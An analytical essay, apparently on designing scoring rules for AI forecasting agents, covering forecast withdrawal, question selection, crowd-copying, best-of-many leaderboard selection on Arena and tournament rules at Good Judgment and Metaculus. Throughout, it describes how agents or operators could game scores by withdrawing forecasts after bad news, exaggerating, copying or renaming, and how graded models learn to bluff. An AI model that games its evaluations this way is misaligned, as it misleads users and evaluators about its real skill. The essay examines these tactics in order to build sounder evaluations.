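Suppose the agent knows that the true probability is q, while the reference is still at r. The charge for leaving then differs from the expected score for staying by

(r − q)(1 − 2p).

The difference is proportional to the error in the reference because the expected score of a fixed forecast is linear in the probability used to evaluate it, as *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) explains for scoring rules in general. Random errors therefore cancel out, provided the agent can't tell their direction.

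An agent with private information can tell when withdrawing a forecast would improve its score. If the agent and the market are both at 80% and the agent learns that the real chance is 30%, its expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.46 if it stays at 80% and 0.21 if it updates to 30%. Withdrawing gives it a score of only 0.16, because settlement uses the market's probability. The agent does best by withdrawing, like an insider selling shares before bad news comes out, and the public never sees the 30% estimate.

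An agent can do this even when the market is well calibrated. Events priced at 80% might happen 80% of the time overall, but 90% of the time on half of the questions and 70% on the other half. If the agent can tell the halves apart, it can withdraw its 80% forecasts only from the 70% half and improve its score by 0.06 on each.

Thin markets, where few people trade, are worse. The quoted price may be days old or come from a single small bet. A trader selling a large position would push the price down, but an agent that settles at the quoted price avoids that loss.

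The agent may even be able to move the reference. Sempere and Lawsen recount how a dubious polling firm called Delphi Analytica published a survey in 2017 showing the singer Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a share in her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, then recovered to 70 by the end of the day. An agent that had forecast only a 20% chance of her re-election would have owed 0.508 at the original price and 0.418 at the bottom. (The firm denied that it was trying to move the market.)

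An average price over the week after withdrawal would be harder to manipulate and would give the market time to reflect private news. A longer delay is likely to give a better reference. If settlement waits until the outcome is known, it becomes the same as carry-forward.

The scorer could also try to correct for a bad reference. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes surrogate scoring rules, which use other people's forecasts to guess the outcome, estimate how often such guesses are wrong, and adjust the scores to compensate. This method needs data from many questions, and it can't detect when one agent knows something unusual about a single question.

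Witkowski et al. tested a proxy built from a crowd's forecasts, using 5,728 forecasts by 426 people. They averaged the forecasts on each question and then moved the average toward 0% or 100%, so that 70% became about 84%. They admit that such a proxy will be slightly biased, but thought forecasters were unlikely to know the direction of the bias. An AI agent that can compare thousands of old crowd forecasts with their outcomes might well work it out, so carry-forward seems safer unless the market is heavily traded or the outcome won't be known for a very long time.

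### Choosing which questions to answer

An agent can protect its average score without withdrawing forecasts by skipping questions that are likely to worsen it. By the first theorem of Sempere and Lawsen, used in the opening section, an agent with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip every question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even if it knows that probability exactly.

Their second theorem is that if an agent's average score is b², any forecast between b and 1 − b will worsen that average whether or not the event happens. For example, if the average is 0.09, b is 0.3. A forecast of 40% scores 0.16 if the event doesn't happen and 0.36 if it does, so it worsens the average even if 40% was the correct probability.

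Subtracting the crowd's score doesn't solve the problem if the platform still averages the results. According to the third theorem, an agent should answer only where it expects to beat the crowd by more than its current average margin. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and the agent knows it won't happen. The agent's forecast of 0% beats the crowd's by only 0.05² = 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen halve this figure, which doesn't affect the argument. In their experience, good forecasters beat the crowd by 0.05 or more on average, so this forecast would lower a good agent's standing.

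Adding up the agent's margins over the reference, instead of averaging them, removes that penalty. If the reference is r and the agent knows the true probability q, it expects to gain (q − r)² on each question, so every correction raises its expected total. The platform must add up these margins rather than raw Brier scores, because lower Brier scores are better and an agent that never answered a question would get the best possible raw total.

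Total scores are biased too, because they reward forecasting on more questions. An agent that gains 0.001 on each of 1,000 questions totals 1.0 and beats one that gains 0.015 on each of 50 questions, which totals 0.75. This favors operators with plenty of computing power. But an agent with a limited budget will still spend it on questions where the crowd is weakest, which is at least useful to the crowd.

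Several AI evaluations adjust for difficulty to try to make scores on different sets of questions comparable. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) subtracts the mean Brier score of all systems on each question. ForecastBench stopped ranking forecasters by plain Brier scores once they no longer all answered the same questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, explains in *How well can large language models predict the future?* For questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench now measures difficulty by the market's Brier score.

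*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that in the institute's simulations, rankings by the adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores. But Dominus also found that when the market's score got worse by 1 point, the average forecaster's got worse by only about 0.67. Subtracting the full point therefore gives the average forecaster too much credit on questions where the market scores poorly, and an agent could improve its adjusted score by choosing more of them.

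Difficulty adjustments also depend on when the scorer records the reference probability. The ignorant agent's 500 surviving forecasts score 0.15 better than the public probability on the day the questions opened, but 0.01 worse than the public probability after the news. An agent that reads the news before choosing which forecasts to keep should have to beat a reference that includes the news.

### Why a weak agent stays away

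An honest agent can expect to lose to forecasters who know more, though never to a constant forecast of 50%. Suppose its rivals have read the news and forecast 90% or 10% on each question, while the agent has not and forecasts 50% on everything. The agent's forecasts are honest and calibrated, but their average Brier score is 0.25 and its rivals' is 0.09, so it loses by an average of 0.16 per question.

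If absence scores zero, this agent gains 0.16 per question by not forecasting. Metaculus peer scores compare each forecaster with the others on the same question and always sum to zero, so someone must score below zero unless everyone ties. A forecaster who expects a negative score does better by withdrawing, even under a proper scoring rule, because properness guarantees only that an agent that does forecast should report what it believes.

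Choosing which questions to answer can make a weak agent's record look strong. Suppose an agent beats its peers by 10 points on sports, which make up 20% of the questions, and loses by 10 on everything else. If it answers every question, it averages −6. If it answers only the sports questions, it averages +10 on those, and its total is also positive. That record fairly reflects its skill at sports but would mislead a reader who wants to know how well it forecasts elections.

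When the crowd's forecast is visible, an agent can do even better by copying it. The fourth theorem of Sempere and Lawsen applies when a forecaster's score is compared with the average of everyone's individual scores. Suppose two people forecast 20% and 60%, so the crowd's average is 40%. If the event doesn't happen, their scores are 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.20, while an agent that copies the 40% forecast gets 0.16. If it happens, the individual scores average 0.40 and the copier gets 0.36. Either way, the copier scores 0.04 better than the average without knowing anything about the question.

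A weak agent therefore has reason to copy the crowd's forecast if it can see it, and otherwise to skip the question. To measure the agent's skill, a platform has to require independent answers to a fixed set of questions. Sempere and Lawsen suggest having every forecaster answer every question, which is a lot to ask of volunteers but practical for software.

### Credit for "I don't know"

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they score a model that can either answer a factual question or say it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models learn to bluff because of how they are usually graded. A correct answer gets 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get 0, so any guess with a chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines,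 nine gave no credit for abstaining and the other gave partial credit at most.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others. A model that abstains on the other 40 scores 60, while one that guesses scores 70 on average. This scoring rewards guessing, and training can too. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, so a model can learn to sound sure before it is tested on any benchmark.

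Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A correct answer gets 1 point, "I don't know" gets 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability q of being right then expects

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if q is greater than t. For a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1 point, and the bluffing model in the example drops from 70 to 40. For a threshold of 90% it is 9 points. (For 75% it should be 3, although the paper prints 2.)

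High penalties magnify the effect of grading errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that an answer can fail an exact-match test because the grader's list of accepted answers is incomplete. With a penalty of 9, a model whose right answer is marked wrong scores 10 points lower than it should. Forecasters run the same risk when a platform resolves a badly worded question the wrong way.

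Abstention matters less for probability forecasts than for factual answers because a probability can express doubt. An agent that has studied a question and found it evenly balanced can say 50% and be scored on it. An agent that abstains indicates that it has not studied the question or considers it outside its competence. Filling gaps with 50% is convenient for scoring, but readers can then no longer tell these cases apart.

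The argument for giving credit to abstention applies only partly to withdrawal. A language model that says "I don't know" decides with the same information it would have used to answer. A forecaster who withdraws has already made a claim, has seen later news, and may owe notice to users who acted on the claim. A scoring rule can give zero to a forecaster who never enters and still keep a withdrawn forecast's score for the days it stood.

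The case for announcing the rule does carry over. Kalai and colleagues point out that when the penalty is secret, a model can't adjust its caution to match, and no single model will be best for every penalty. Likewise, the scorer needs to state before an agent enters a question whether withdrawing will carry no penalty, forfeit the rest of the forecast's score, or incur a settlement charge.

### Should withdrawal be free?

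The best reason to let agents withdraw freely is that stale forecasts mislead people. They also make the crowd forecast slow to respond to news. If nine agents entered 50% months ago and stopped paying attention, and a tenth reads the news and enters 90%, their average moves only to 54%. Sempere and Lawsen call such crowd forecasts "sticky", and link the problem to people who copy the community forecast on many questions for a few extra points and then rarely return. A platform can give recent forecasts more weight, but it is simpler if the nine withdraw.

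In the version of Good Judgment Open's rules that Sempere and Lawsen analyze, forecasters can't withdraw, so a neglected forecast keeps hurting its owner's relative score. This encourages people to update, but it can't influence an agent whose operator has switched it off, and that agent's old forecasts remain in the average until the question closes. A penalty for leaving could also discourage cautious agents from entering questions, especially long ones that they may not still be running to update.

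On the other hand, an agent that can withdraw without penalty risks less by exaggerating. The agent that opened at 90% on questions it considered 50-50 was responding sensibly to a record-keeper who dropped withdrawn questions. Users would have seen months of false confidence before the withdrawals began.

A platform can largely address both concerns by handling display and scoring separately. As soon as an agent withdraws a forecast, the platform should remove it from the crowd's forecast and clearly mark it as withdrawn on the agent's page. The scorer can still carry the withdrawn forecast forward in the agent's track record. Withdrawing then earns the same score as leaving the stale forecast up, so it neither penalizes honest agents nor rewards dishonest ones.

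An extra penalty for withdrawing a forecast seems unnecessary if missing forecasts score zero and the weights are fixed. The agent keeps its losses from before it withdrew, and afterward it gets the same score as if it had forecast 50%. But if readers are likely to divide by coverage or compare average scores, as they usually do, it is better to carry the agent's last forecast forward and keep scoring it.

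### Analysts who stop covering a stock

Stock analysts can withdraw without appearing to, because an analyst who loses faith in a company can stop writing about it instead of downgrading it. McNichols and O'Brien (1997), in *Self-selection and analyst coverage*, studied how often this happens. Their sample included 523 analysts at 129 brokerage firms, covering 3,774 companies, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Trouble with Good News* (1997).

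They found that analysts tended to add stocks when their information was favorable and drop them when it was unfavorable, so the last report before an analyst dropped a stock rarely contained the bad news. Return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' investment) was highest for companies that analysts had just added, followed by companies they already covered, companies they dropped, and companies that nobody in the sample covered.

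Even the analysts who did report bad news took longer to do so than those reporting good news. The median time was 98 days between upgrades and 127 between downgrades. Stanford Graduate School of Business suggests that some analysts wait to see whether the next news will be better, or let someone else go first to protect their relations with the company's managers.

Analysts can distort a track record this way without intending to. McNichols' explanations are mostly commercial. Any investor might buy a promising stock, but only its current owners can easily act on advice to sell, and the company may be a client for the brokerage's investment bank. Analysts also have limited time, and their customers may lose interest in an unprofitable company. Whatever the motive, someone who averages the surviving recommendations will find analysts too optimistic about companies in general, because the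 pessimists have stopped making recommendations.

*Uncovering Expected Returns* (2016) later used the pattern in reverse. It assumes that analysts with limited time prefer to cover companies they expect to do well, and treats the amount of coverage as evidence of those expectations. A forecasting agent's withdrawals could be just as informative. In the 1,000-question example, 450 of the 500 withdrawn questions resolve No, so a reader who took each withdrawal of an 80% forecast as a prediction of No would be right 90% of the time. The reader can do this only if the platform shows who withdrew, what their forecast was, and when they withdrew it.

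## Choosing the best record among many agents and versions

An operator can hide bad forecasts by withdrawing whole agents instead of individual forecasts. It can run many agents, keep a complete and correctly dated log for each, and show customers only the one that did best. That agent's log will pass every check, because the bad forecasts are in the other agents' logs.

### A hundred agents that guess

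Suppose an operator runs 100 agents, and each guesses at random on 20 yes-or-no questions with even odds. Any one agent has a 2.1% chance of getting 15 or more right. The chance that at least one of the 100 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.021)^100 = 88%.

If the agents put 80% on each guess, one with 15 right out of 20 has a Brier score of 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.19, much better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The 100 agents together average 0.34. Unlike an agent that commits to many answer sheets, each of these agents made one set of forecasts and revealed all of it.

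An operator with only one agent can get the same result by renaming it after every failed set of 20 questions. The operator would need 48 names on average.

Longer records reduce the effect but don't remove it. The best of 100 guessing agents typically gets 15 or 16 out of 20 questions right, but only 62 or 63 out of 100. These figures assume the questions are unrelated. If all 20 depend on the same election, two agents that bet opposite ways are enough to produce a nearly perfect record.

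Selecting the best record also favors agents that forecast with more confidence. With 15 of 20 answers right, an agent that said 80% each time gets a Brier score of 0.19, and one that said 60% gets 0.21, where lower is better. With only 10 right, the 80% agent does much worse, scoring 0.34 against 0.26, but the operator doesn't show anyone that record.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

AI companies have been able to choose the best record among several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each model, much like a chess rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers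 found that some companies tested several private variants at once and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the leaderboard for image understanding. Google tested 10, and the researchers found none from academic labs.

The researchers couldn't see the private scores, so they ran their own test. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, the AI company where many of them work. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models scored between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

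The gap between the identical copies is pure luck. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11, so two identical models would differ by 12 points on average. The same standard error can be used to estimate roughly how much luck raises the best score when a company tests many equally good variants.

| Variants tested | Average luck in the best score | With four times as many votes |
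|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 11 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 12 points |

Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but their figures for it are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points from 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points from 20. In another simulation, a weaker family of models outranked a stronger one because its developer could test many variants, while the stronger family's developer submitted only one.

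LMArena's organizers dispute these numbers in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, arguing that the simulated gain depends on a spread between variants that the researchers chose arbitrarily. In the organizers' own simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and they expect it to fade as new votes arrive. They also point out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, and that any company may test as many variants as the site has room for.

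Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants. A company that tests 27 variants may find one that is really better, and a benchmark should help it do that. Only the part of the gain that comes from luck is a problem. This is a good objection to the 100-point figure, but even 11 points matter on a crowded leaderboard. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, note that the top model beat the 20th in only 58% of contests. That corresponds to a gap of about 56 points, or 3 points per place, so 11 points would be worth about four places.

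A company may also test a different model from the one it releases. Willison (2025) quotes Arena as saying Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the public version separately.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues called for the site to ban score retractions and permanently publish the result of every submission, including private variants. They also proposed limiting how many private variants each company could test at once, perhaps to three.

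Arena chose a milder remedy. In September 2025, it began marking a model's score as "preliminary" if the company had tested the model anonymously before release. The mark stays until enough new votes come in. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy as of April 30, 2026, says that nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun. Companies may still test several unreleased variants, see the results privately and withdraw any they dislike. A reworded version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules.

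New votes solve the problem completely only if the old ones no longer count. If luck adds 11 points to a score based on 3,000 private votes, and Arena averages those votes with 2,000 new ones, about 7 of the points remain. Hays and colleagues conclude that companies can't benefit from lucky private tests if the ranking uses only data collected after release. A forecasting platform can apply the same rule by ignoring every forecast made before an agent's public launch.

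The site also removed models without announcement. Singh and colleagues found that it had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models to voters, although its code listed only 47 as retired. Removing models can distort the scores of those that remain. In a simulation with four models, the researchers retired one halfway through and changed the mix of tasks at the same time. Two of the others then ranked too high, because their early wins against the retired model still counted and they were never compared with it on the new tasks. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. Forecasting platforms that score agents against each other need a similar list, since a retired agent's old forecasts still affect its rivals' scores.

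### Naming the favorite in advance

Entering many agents gives a developer an advantage even when every result is published, because readers mostly look at the top of the list. Hays and colleagues compare each extra copy of a model to a lottery ticket. If 10 companies have equally good models and enter one each, every company has a 10% chance of coming first. If one company enters 10 copies while the others still enter one, its chance rises to 53%. In simulations based on Arena's scores from January 2026, some models rose seven or more places when their developer added a single copy.

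Their remedy is to make each company rank its own models. No model can then score higher than any model the company ranked above it. Suppose Cohere had ranked its two identical copies before the vote. If the copy it ranked first got 1,069, that score would stand. If that copy got 1,052, the other copy's score would be lowered from 1,069 to 1,052. Cohere couldn't have known which copy would be lucky, so its best score would average 1,060.5, the same as if it had entered only one.

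The same rule would apply to an operator with 100 guessing agents. None of the other 99 could score higher than the agent the operator had ranked first, however well they did. That first agent has a 2.1% chance of getting 15 right.

The ranking is harmful if the operator doesn't know which of its agents is best, because a very good agent ranked low would be given a worse agent's score. Hays and colleagues therefore suggest a version that ignores the ranking when the agents' margins of error no longer overlap. Those margins have to be wide enough to allow for the number of agents compared, or some will fail to overlap just by chance.

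### Funds that begin in private

Investment companies selected track records this way long before AI companies did. A company starts several mutual funds with a little of its own money, waits until they have a record, then opens some to the public and closes the others. Evans (2010), in *Mutual Fund Incubation*, found that funds in this private stage beat other funds by 3.5%, adjusted for risk. When they opened to the public, they attracted more money than other funds but no longer outperformed them.

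The closed funds are hard to find because many never appear in commercial databases. *Does Alpha Really Matter?* (Evans, 2009) traced them through reports that the companies had to file with the SEC. The funds that the companies opened had returned over 13% a year more than those they closed. After adjusting for risk, the difference was not statistically significant, so the companies seem to have selected funds for high returns rather than skill.

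In *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, Shirley and Stark (2016) found a similar average advantage of up to 3.41% a year, but many of the funds that companies opened to the public had done badly in private. Companies tended to open these weaker funds in categories that were attracting a lot of money.

Excluding small funds did not remove the bias from fund databases. Evans found that it disappeared when he filtered returns either by the fund's age or by the date its ticker was created. A ticker is the short code that identifies a fund to investors. Its creation date is useful because the company can't backdate it after seeing the results.

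For forecasting agents, the equivalent rule is that the track record starts at public registration. The operator can still test 100 agents in private and register the one that got 15 questions right, but those answers don't count toward its score, and it will get about 10 of the next 20 questions right. The rule burdens honest operators, whose agents may have no public score for a year if their questions take a year to resolve.

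A registration date does not prevent selective reporting if operators can hide some of the agents they register. *Star Creation*, a critique of fund incubation, explains that the SEC stops companies from advertising returns earned before registration. But a company can register several funds, wait, and then advertise only the winners without telling investors about the selection. An agent registry must therefore show every agent an operator has registered, including those it has shut down, beside the one it advertises.

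### When an agent becomes a different agent

Operators often replace the model behind an agent, rewrite its prompt, or give it a new search tool. If each change creates a new agent, the operator can discard a bad record by changing one word of the prompt. But if the record carries over after every change, users may judge a weak new model by the forecasts of a strong old one.

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model, its stored instructions and memories, and the procedure for using it. The researchers gave three open models the same persona, memories and rules, and tested in 5,760 runs whether they would follow workplace policies under pressure. All three generated promises to comply. Replacing one model with another significantly changed the agent's behavior in some cases and made no measurable difference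 in others. The researchers counted a change only if it exceeded the variation between repeated runs of the same model.

An agent's memories can also affect its behavior, so restoring an old prompt may not restore the old agent. In a small experiment with GPT-4.1 mini, *Layered Mutability* (2026) replaced an agent's cautious self-description with a more decisive one and let it build up memories. Restoring the cautious description did not bring back the original behavior while those memories remained.

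Neither experiment tested forecasting, but the comparison with repeated runs would also work for forecasts. A platform could give the old version the same 200 questions twice and the new version once. If the old version's two sets of forecasts differ by 3 percentage points on average, and the new version's forecasts differ from them by 9, the platform should treat the new version as a different forecaster. The operator shouldn't choose the questions, because an operator could pick easy ones on which any two versions would agree.

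Arena mostly avoids the question by listing variants separately. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* includes separate entries for models with different reasoning settings or surrounding software, and for one image model on different hosting services. When the image model grok-imagine-image changed in 2026, Arena added a date to the old version's name and gave the plain name to the new one. This makes comparisons fair, but a customer who sees only the latest entry may not learn about the earlier ones.

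A forecasting platform can instead show two scores, one for the agent's current version and one for all its versions combined. The platform gives the agent a new version number whenever its model, prompt, tools or memory system changes. Suppose version 1 scored 0.30 on 400 questions and version 2 has scored 0.15 on 40, where lower is better. The combined score is 0.29. Customers can see that the new version looks better, that the evidence is thin, and that most of the forecasts the operator has sold were poor. If the two versions' scores were swapped, the combined score of 0.16 would hide the decline, so the platform has to show the current version's score too.

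The new version also needs to take over the old one's standing forecasts. Otherwise, an operator could effectively withdraw all of version 1's forecasts after bad news by retiring it. The platform can keep scoring those forecasts in the combined record until version 2 revises them. They should also stay in version 1's own record, so that retiring it doesn't improve its score.

### Making new names expensive

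All of this fails if the operator can return under a name that nobody connects with the old one. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an AI agent that can either work honestly or exploit its reputation once and start again. In simplified form, cheating pays if

immediate gain > reputation lost + cost of restarting + deposit lost.

A good reputation gives the agent more to lose, but it also attracts larger customers, so the agent can take more from them. Gatta and colleagues are particularly concerned about systems such as ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, where an agent's history is public but a new identity may cost very little.

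A deposit makes it more expensive for an operator to abandon an agent. The operator could get the money back once all the agent's forecasts have resolved, and lose it if the agent disappears first. A wrong forecast shouldn't forfeit the deposit, since even a perfectly calibrated agent is wrong on one in five of its 80% forecasts. Gatta and colleagues warn that deposits also make honest work more expensive, which can reduce the effort an agent puts into it. A refundable deposit also does little to stop an operator that keeps all 100 agents running and advertises only one.

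A registration fee does affect that operator. If a lucky record of 15 out of 20 is worth $50,000 and takes 48 names on average, the fee would have to be over $1,000 to make the scheme unprofitable. That would keep out many hobbyists and researchers. With a longer required record, the fee could be much lower. A guessing agent has about one chance in 3.5 million of getting 75 out of 100 right, so even a $1 fee would make the same success rate cost about $3.5 million on average.

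### Allowing for the number of agents

Once a registry shows how many agents an operator has, readers can demand stronger evidence from the one with the best record. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of mistaking luck for skill by the number of agents. If that chance is 5% and there are 100 agents, each has to pass a test that a guesser would pass only 0.05% of the time. The table shows how this stricter test affects an agent whose true accuracy is 75%.

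| | 20 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers needed from a single agent | 15 | 59 |
| Right answers needed from the best of 100 | 18 | 67 |
| Chance that the good agent passes as a single agent | 62% | Over 99% |
| Chance that it passes as one of 100 | 9% | About 97% |

On 20 questions, the correction rejects the guessers but also most good agents. On 100 questions, it barely lowers a good agent's chance of passing. The correction is stricter than necessary if the agents are near copies, because 100 agents that make almost the same forecasts don't get 100 separate chances to be lucky.

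The correction also needs to cover agents from different operators. If 1,000 honest operators each register one agent that guesses, about 21 of the agents will get 15 or more out of 20 questions right, and a customer who picks from the top of the leaderboard will probably choose one of them. Disclosure rules can't prevent this, because nobody has hidden anything. The platform can give the leading agents 20 new questions, on which each guesser again has only a 2.1% chance of getting 15 or more right.

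## Rules and results in forecasting tournaments and AI benchmarks

Long before AI agents entered forecasting tournaments, organizers had to decide how to score late, changed and missing forecasts. Some current rules resemble those of the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015.

### The Good Judgment Project

Five university groups competed to forecast world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The Good Judgment Project won. Its volunteers chose which questions to answer and could change a forecast whenever they liked until the question closed. Atanasov (2020) describes how the project scored them:

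- On each day after their first forecast, volunteers got the Brier score of their latest forecast, which carried forward until they changed it.
- For the days before their first forecast, they got the average score of the people in their experimental group who had answered the question.
- If they skipped a question, they got their group's average for the whole question.

The project averaged the scores over days and then over questions, and explained the rules at the start of each season. It wanted people to answer a question when they thought they could beat the average, and to update a forecast whenever they could improve it.

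Under these rules, a forecaster could join late and receive the average score for the missed days, but could not withdraw. Someone who forecast 80% and then saw bad news had to either revise the forecast or keep being scored on it.

Later projects kept this approach but often used the median instead of the average. On a disease-forecasting platform described in *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, participants gained or lost points each day according to whether they beat the median score, and got zero for days before their first forecast. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* also fills in the median for participants who started late.

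Giving absent forecasters the median score instead of the average can matter a lot when a few people are badly wrong. Suppose nine people forecast 10%, one forecasts 90%, and the event doesn't happen. The average Brier score is 0.09, but the median is 0.01. An absent forecaster gets a nearly perfect score under the median rule, so weak forecasters have more reason to skip the question.

*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes a later tournament for systems that combined people and machines. The organizers used the median for individuals who started late, but scored a whole system that submitted nothing on a question as if it had given every answer the same probability. This distinction is sensible because a volunteer may be busy, while a system can answer every question automatically.

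The Good Judgment Project used the scores it filled in for skipped questions only to motivate forecasters. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) left these scores out of their research in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* because including them would have made forecasters look more alike. Because forecasters had chosen their own questions, the researchers also compared each score with the other scores on the same question.

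The resulting track records predicted later performance. After the first 25 questions had closed, when forecasters had answered about 15 of them on average, the researchers picked out the 100 best and 100 worst. Over the remaining questions, the two groups' scores differed by 0.54 standard deviations. However, these forecasters had much less at stake than a company selling an AI agent, and little reason to game their scores. They were paid $150 or $250 a season for answering at least 25 questions, however accurate they were, and competed mainly for a place on the leaderboard or in an elite team.

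The project also shows how easily a scorer could mistake good timing for skill. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, compared forecasts made at different times on questions that stayed open for at least a month. The table shows second-year Brier scores on the original scale, where 0 is perfect and a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

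| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of the previous year's forecasters, and the project put them in teams together. Untrained people forecasting in the last week did about as well as superforecasters forecasting in the first week. If the project had scored only the last forecast, an ordinary forecaster who waited could have matched a superforecaster who answered early and never updated.

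### How Metaculus pays for early forecasts

Metaculus has also changed how it rewards people for forecasting early and often. Until March 2024, it divided tournament prizes in proportion to each person's "take":

take = e^score × coverage.

The score was the sum of the forecaster's gains over the crowd's forecast, measured on a log scale, and coverage was averaged over all the questions in the tournament. A forecaster with a score of 1 had a take of 2.7 with full coverage and 1.36 with half coverage.

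Coverage was a strong defense against copying. If coverage counted only the hidden period at the start of each question, before the crowd's forecast appears, a forecaster who always waited to copy the crowd would have had zero coverage and won nothing.

The exponential was a weakness because it undoes the logarithm that makes the score proper. Suppose a tournament has one question, the crowd is at 50%, and a forecaster believes 80%. If the score is the natural logarithm of the forecaster's probability for the correct answer divided by the crowd's, then e^score is that ratio. The forecaster's expected take is 1.36 with an honest forecast of 80% and 1.59 with a forecast of 99%. Exaggerating therefore raises a forecaster's expected prize money in a large field, where one person's take hardly affects the total.

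Under the new formula, Metaculus adds up each forecaster's peer scores, counting skipped questions as zero, and divides the prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total. Anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Metaculus can give a question less weight if its outcome is closely related to the outcomes of other questions.

Squaring encourages people to answer more questions. A forecaster who does as well as another on each question but answers half as many has half the total score and gets a quarter as much money. Squaring also encourages exaggeration, but much less than the old exponential formula did in a long tournament. For a forecaster with 1,000 points, gaining 20 more raises the square by 40,400 and losing 20 lowers it by 39,600, so the two nearly balance. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. Under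 the old formula, a question that could double or halve a forecaster's take had the same lopsided effect regardless of how many other questions there were.

The new formula doesn't include coverage, so it gives the hidden period less weight. According to a Metaculus document on its scoring choices, this period usually lasts two or three days, but it can last weeks in tournaments. On a 90-day question, someone who waits three days and then copies the crowd misses only 3% of the scored time. Because the crowd usually beats most of its members, the copier can expect a positive peer score for the rest. In 2023, Metaculus answered a reader's question about its new scores by acknowledging that constant copying would earn a high score against a 50% baseline. It expected hidden periods to help only "somewhat", and was considering accuracy measures that would ignore forecasts too close to the crowd's.

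Metaculus gave practical reasons for switching to peer scores. Most forecasters had negative scores when compared with the crowd's forecast, which discouraged them from entering tournaments. Any improvement in how Metaculus calculated that forecast would also lower everybody's scores. Peer scores average zero on each question and don't depend on how the crowd's forecast is calculated.

### Lucky streaks and the burden of updating

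Metaculus first ranked people on a separate leaderboard, meant to reward accuracy over quantity, by their average peer score. The leaders had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. Metaculus then required at least 30 questions, but the leaders had mostly answered between 30 and 40. It finally decided to count each question short of 40 as a zero. Someone who averages +60 on five questions now gets 300/40 = 7.5, well below someone who averages +20 on 40 questions.

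Above 40 questions, the average still discourages forecasters from answering questions they expect to do worse on than usual. Metaculus suggested letting forecasters decide permanently, before their first forecast on a question, whether that question would count toward their average. This would let them specialize without letting them drop the forecasts that went badly.

Metaculus also considered weighting each question by how long the forecaster had a forecast standing. In its example, a forecaster who has averaged +20 on 40 questions joins another halfway through and scores +20 for the remaining half. The time-averaged score for that question is +10, which lowers the forecaster's ordinary average to 19.8, while the weighted average stays at 20. The weighting would have been fairer to latecomers, but risky if forecasters could withdraw, because it would also have given less weight to the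 forecasts they abandoned after bad news.

Metaculus averages scores over time because it wants its public forecasts to stay current, but it acknowledges that someone with excellent judgment can get a poor score just because they forgot to update. It considered using only the last forecast before the hidden period ended, or the one in place 10% of the way through a question's life. Both rules would test judgment without making people follow the news for months, but they would give people no reason to keep their forecasts current.

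By early 2025, Metaculus forecasters could withdraw forecasts when they "don't want to be on the hook to update them" (Metaculus, 2025). Withdrawing also limits the loss from a bad forecast. According to Metaculus' scoring FAQ, a forecast stands until its owner updates it. The FAQ doesn't mention automatic expiry.

### Which forecast counts for an AI agent

In its AI tournaments, Metaculus uses a spot score, which normally grades the forecast a bot has in place when Metaculus reveals the crowd's forecast. A bot can revise its forecast any number of times before then, but later changes don't affect its score, and a bot that has withdrawn its forecast by then gets zero.

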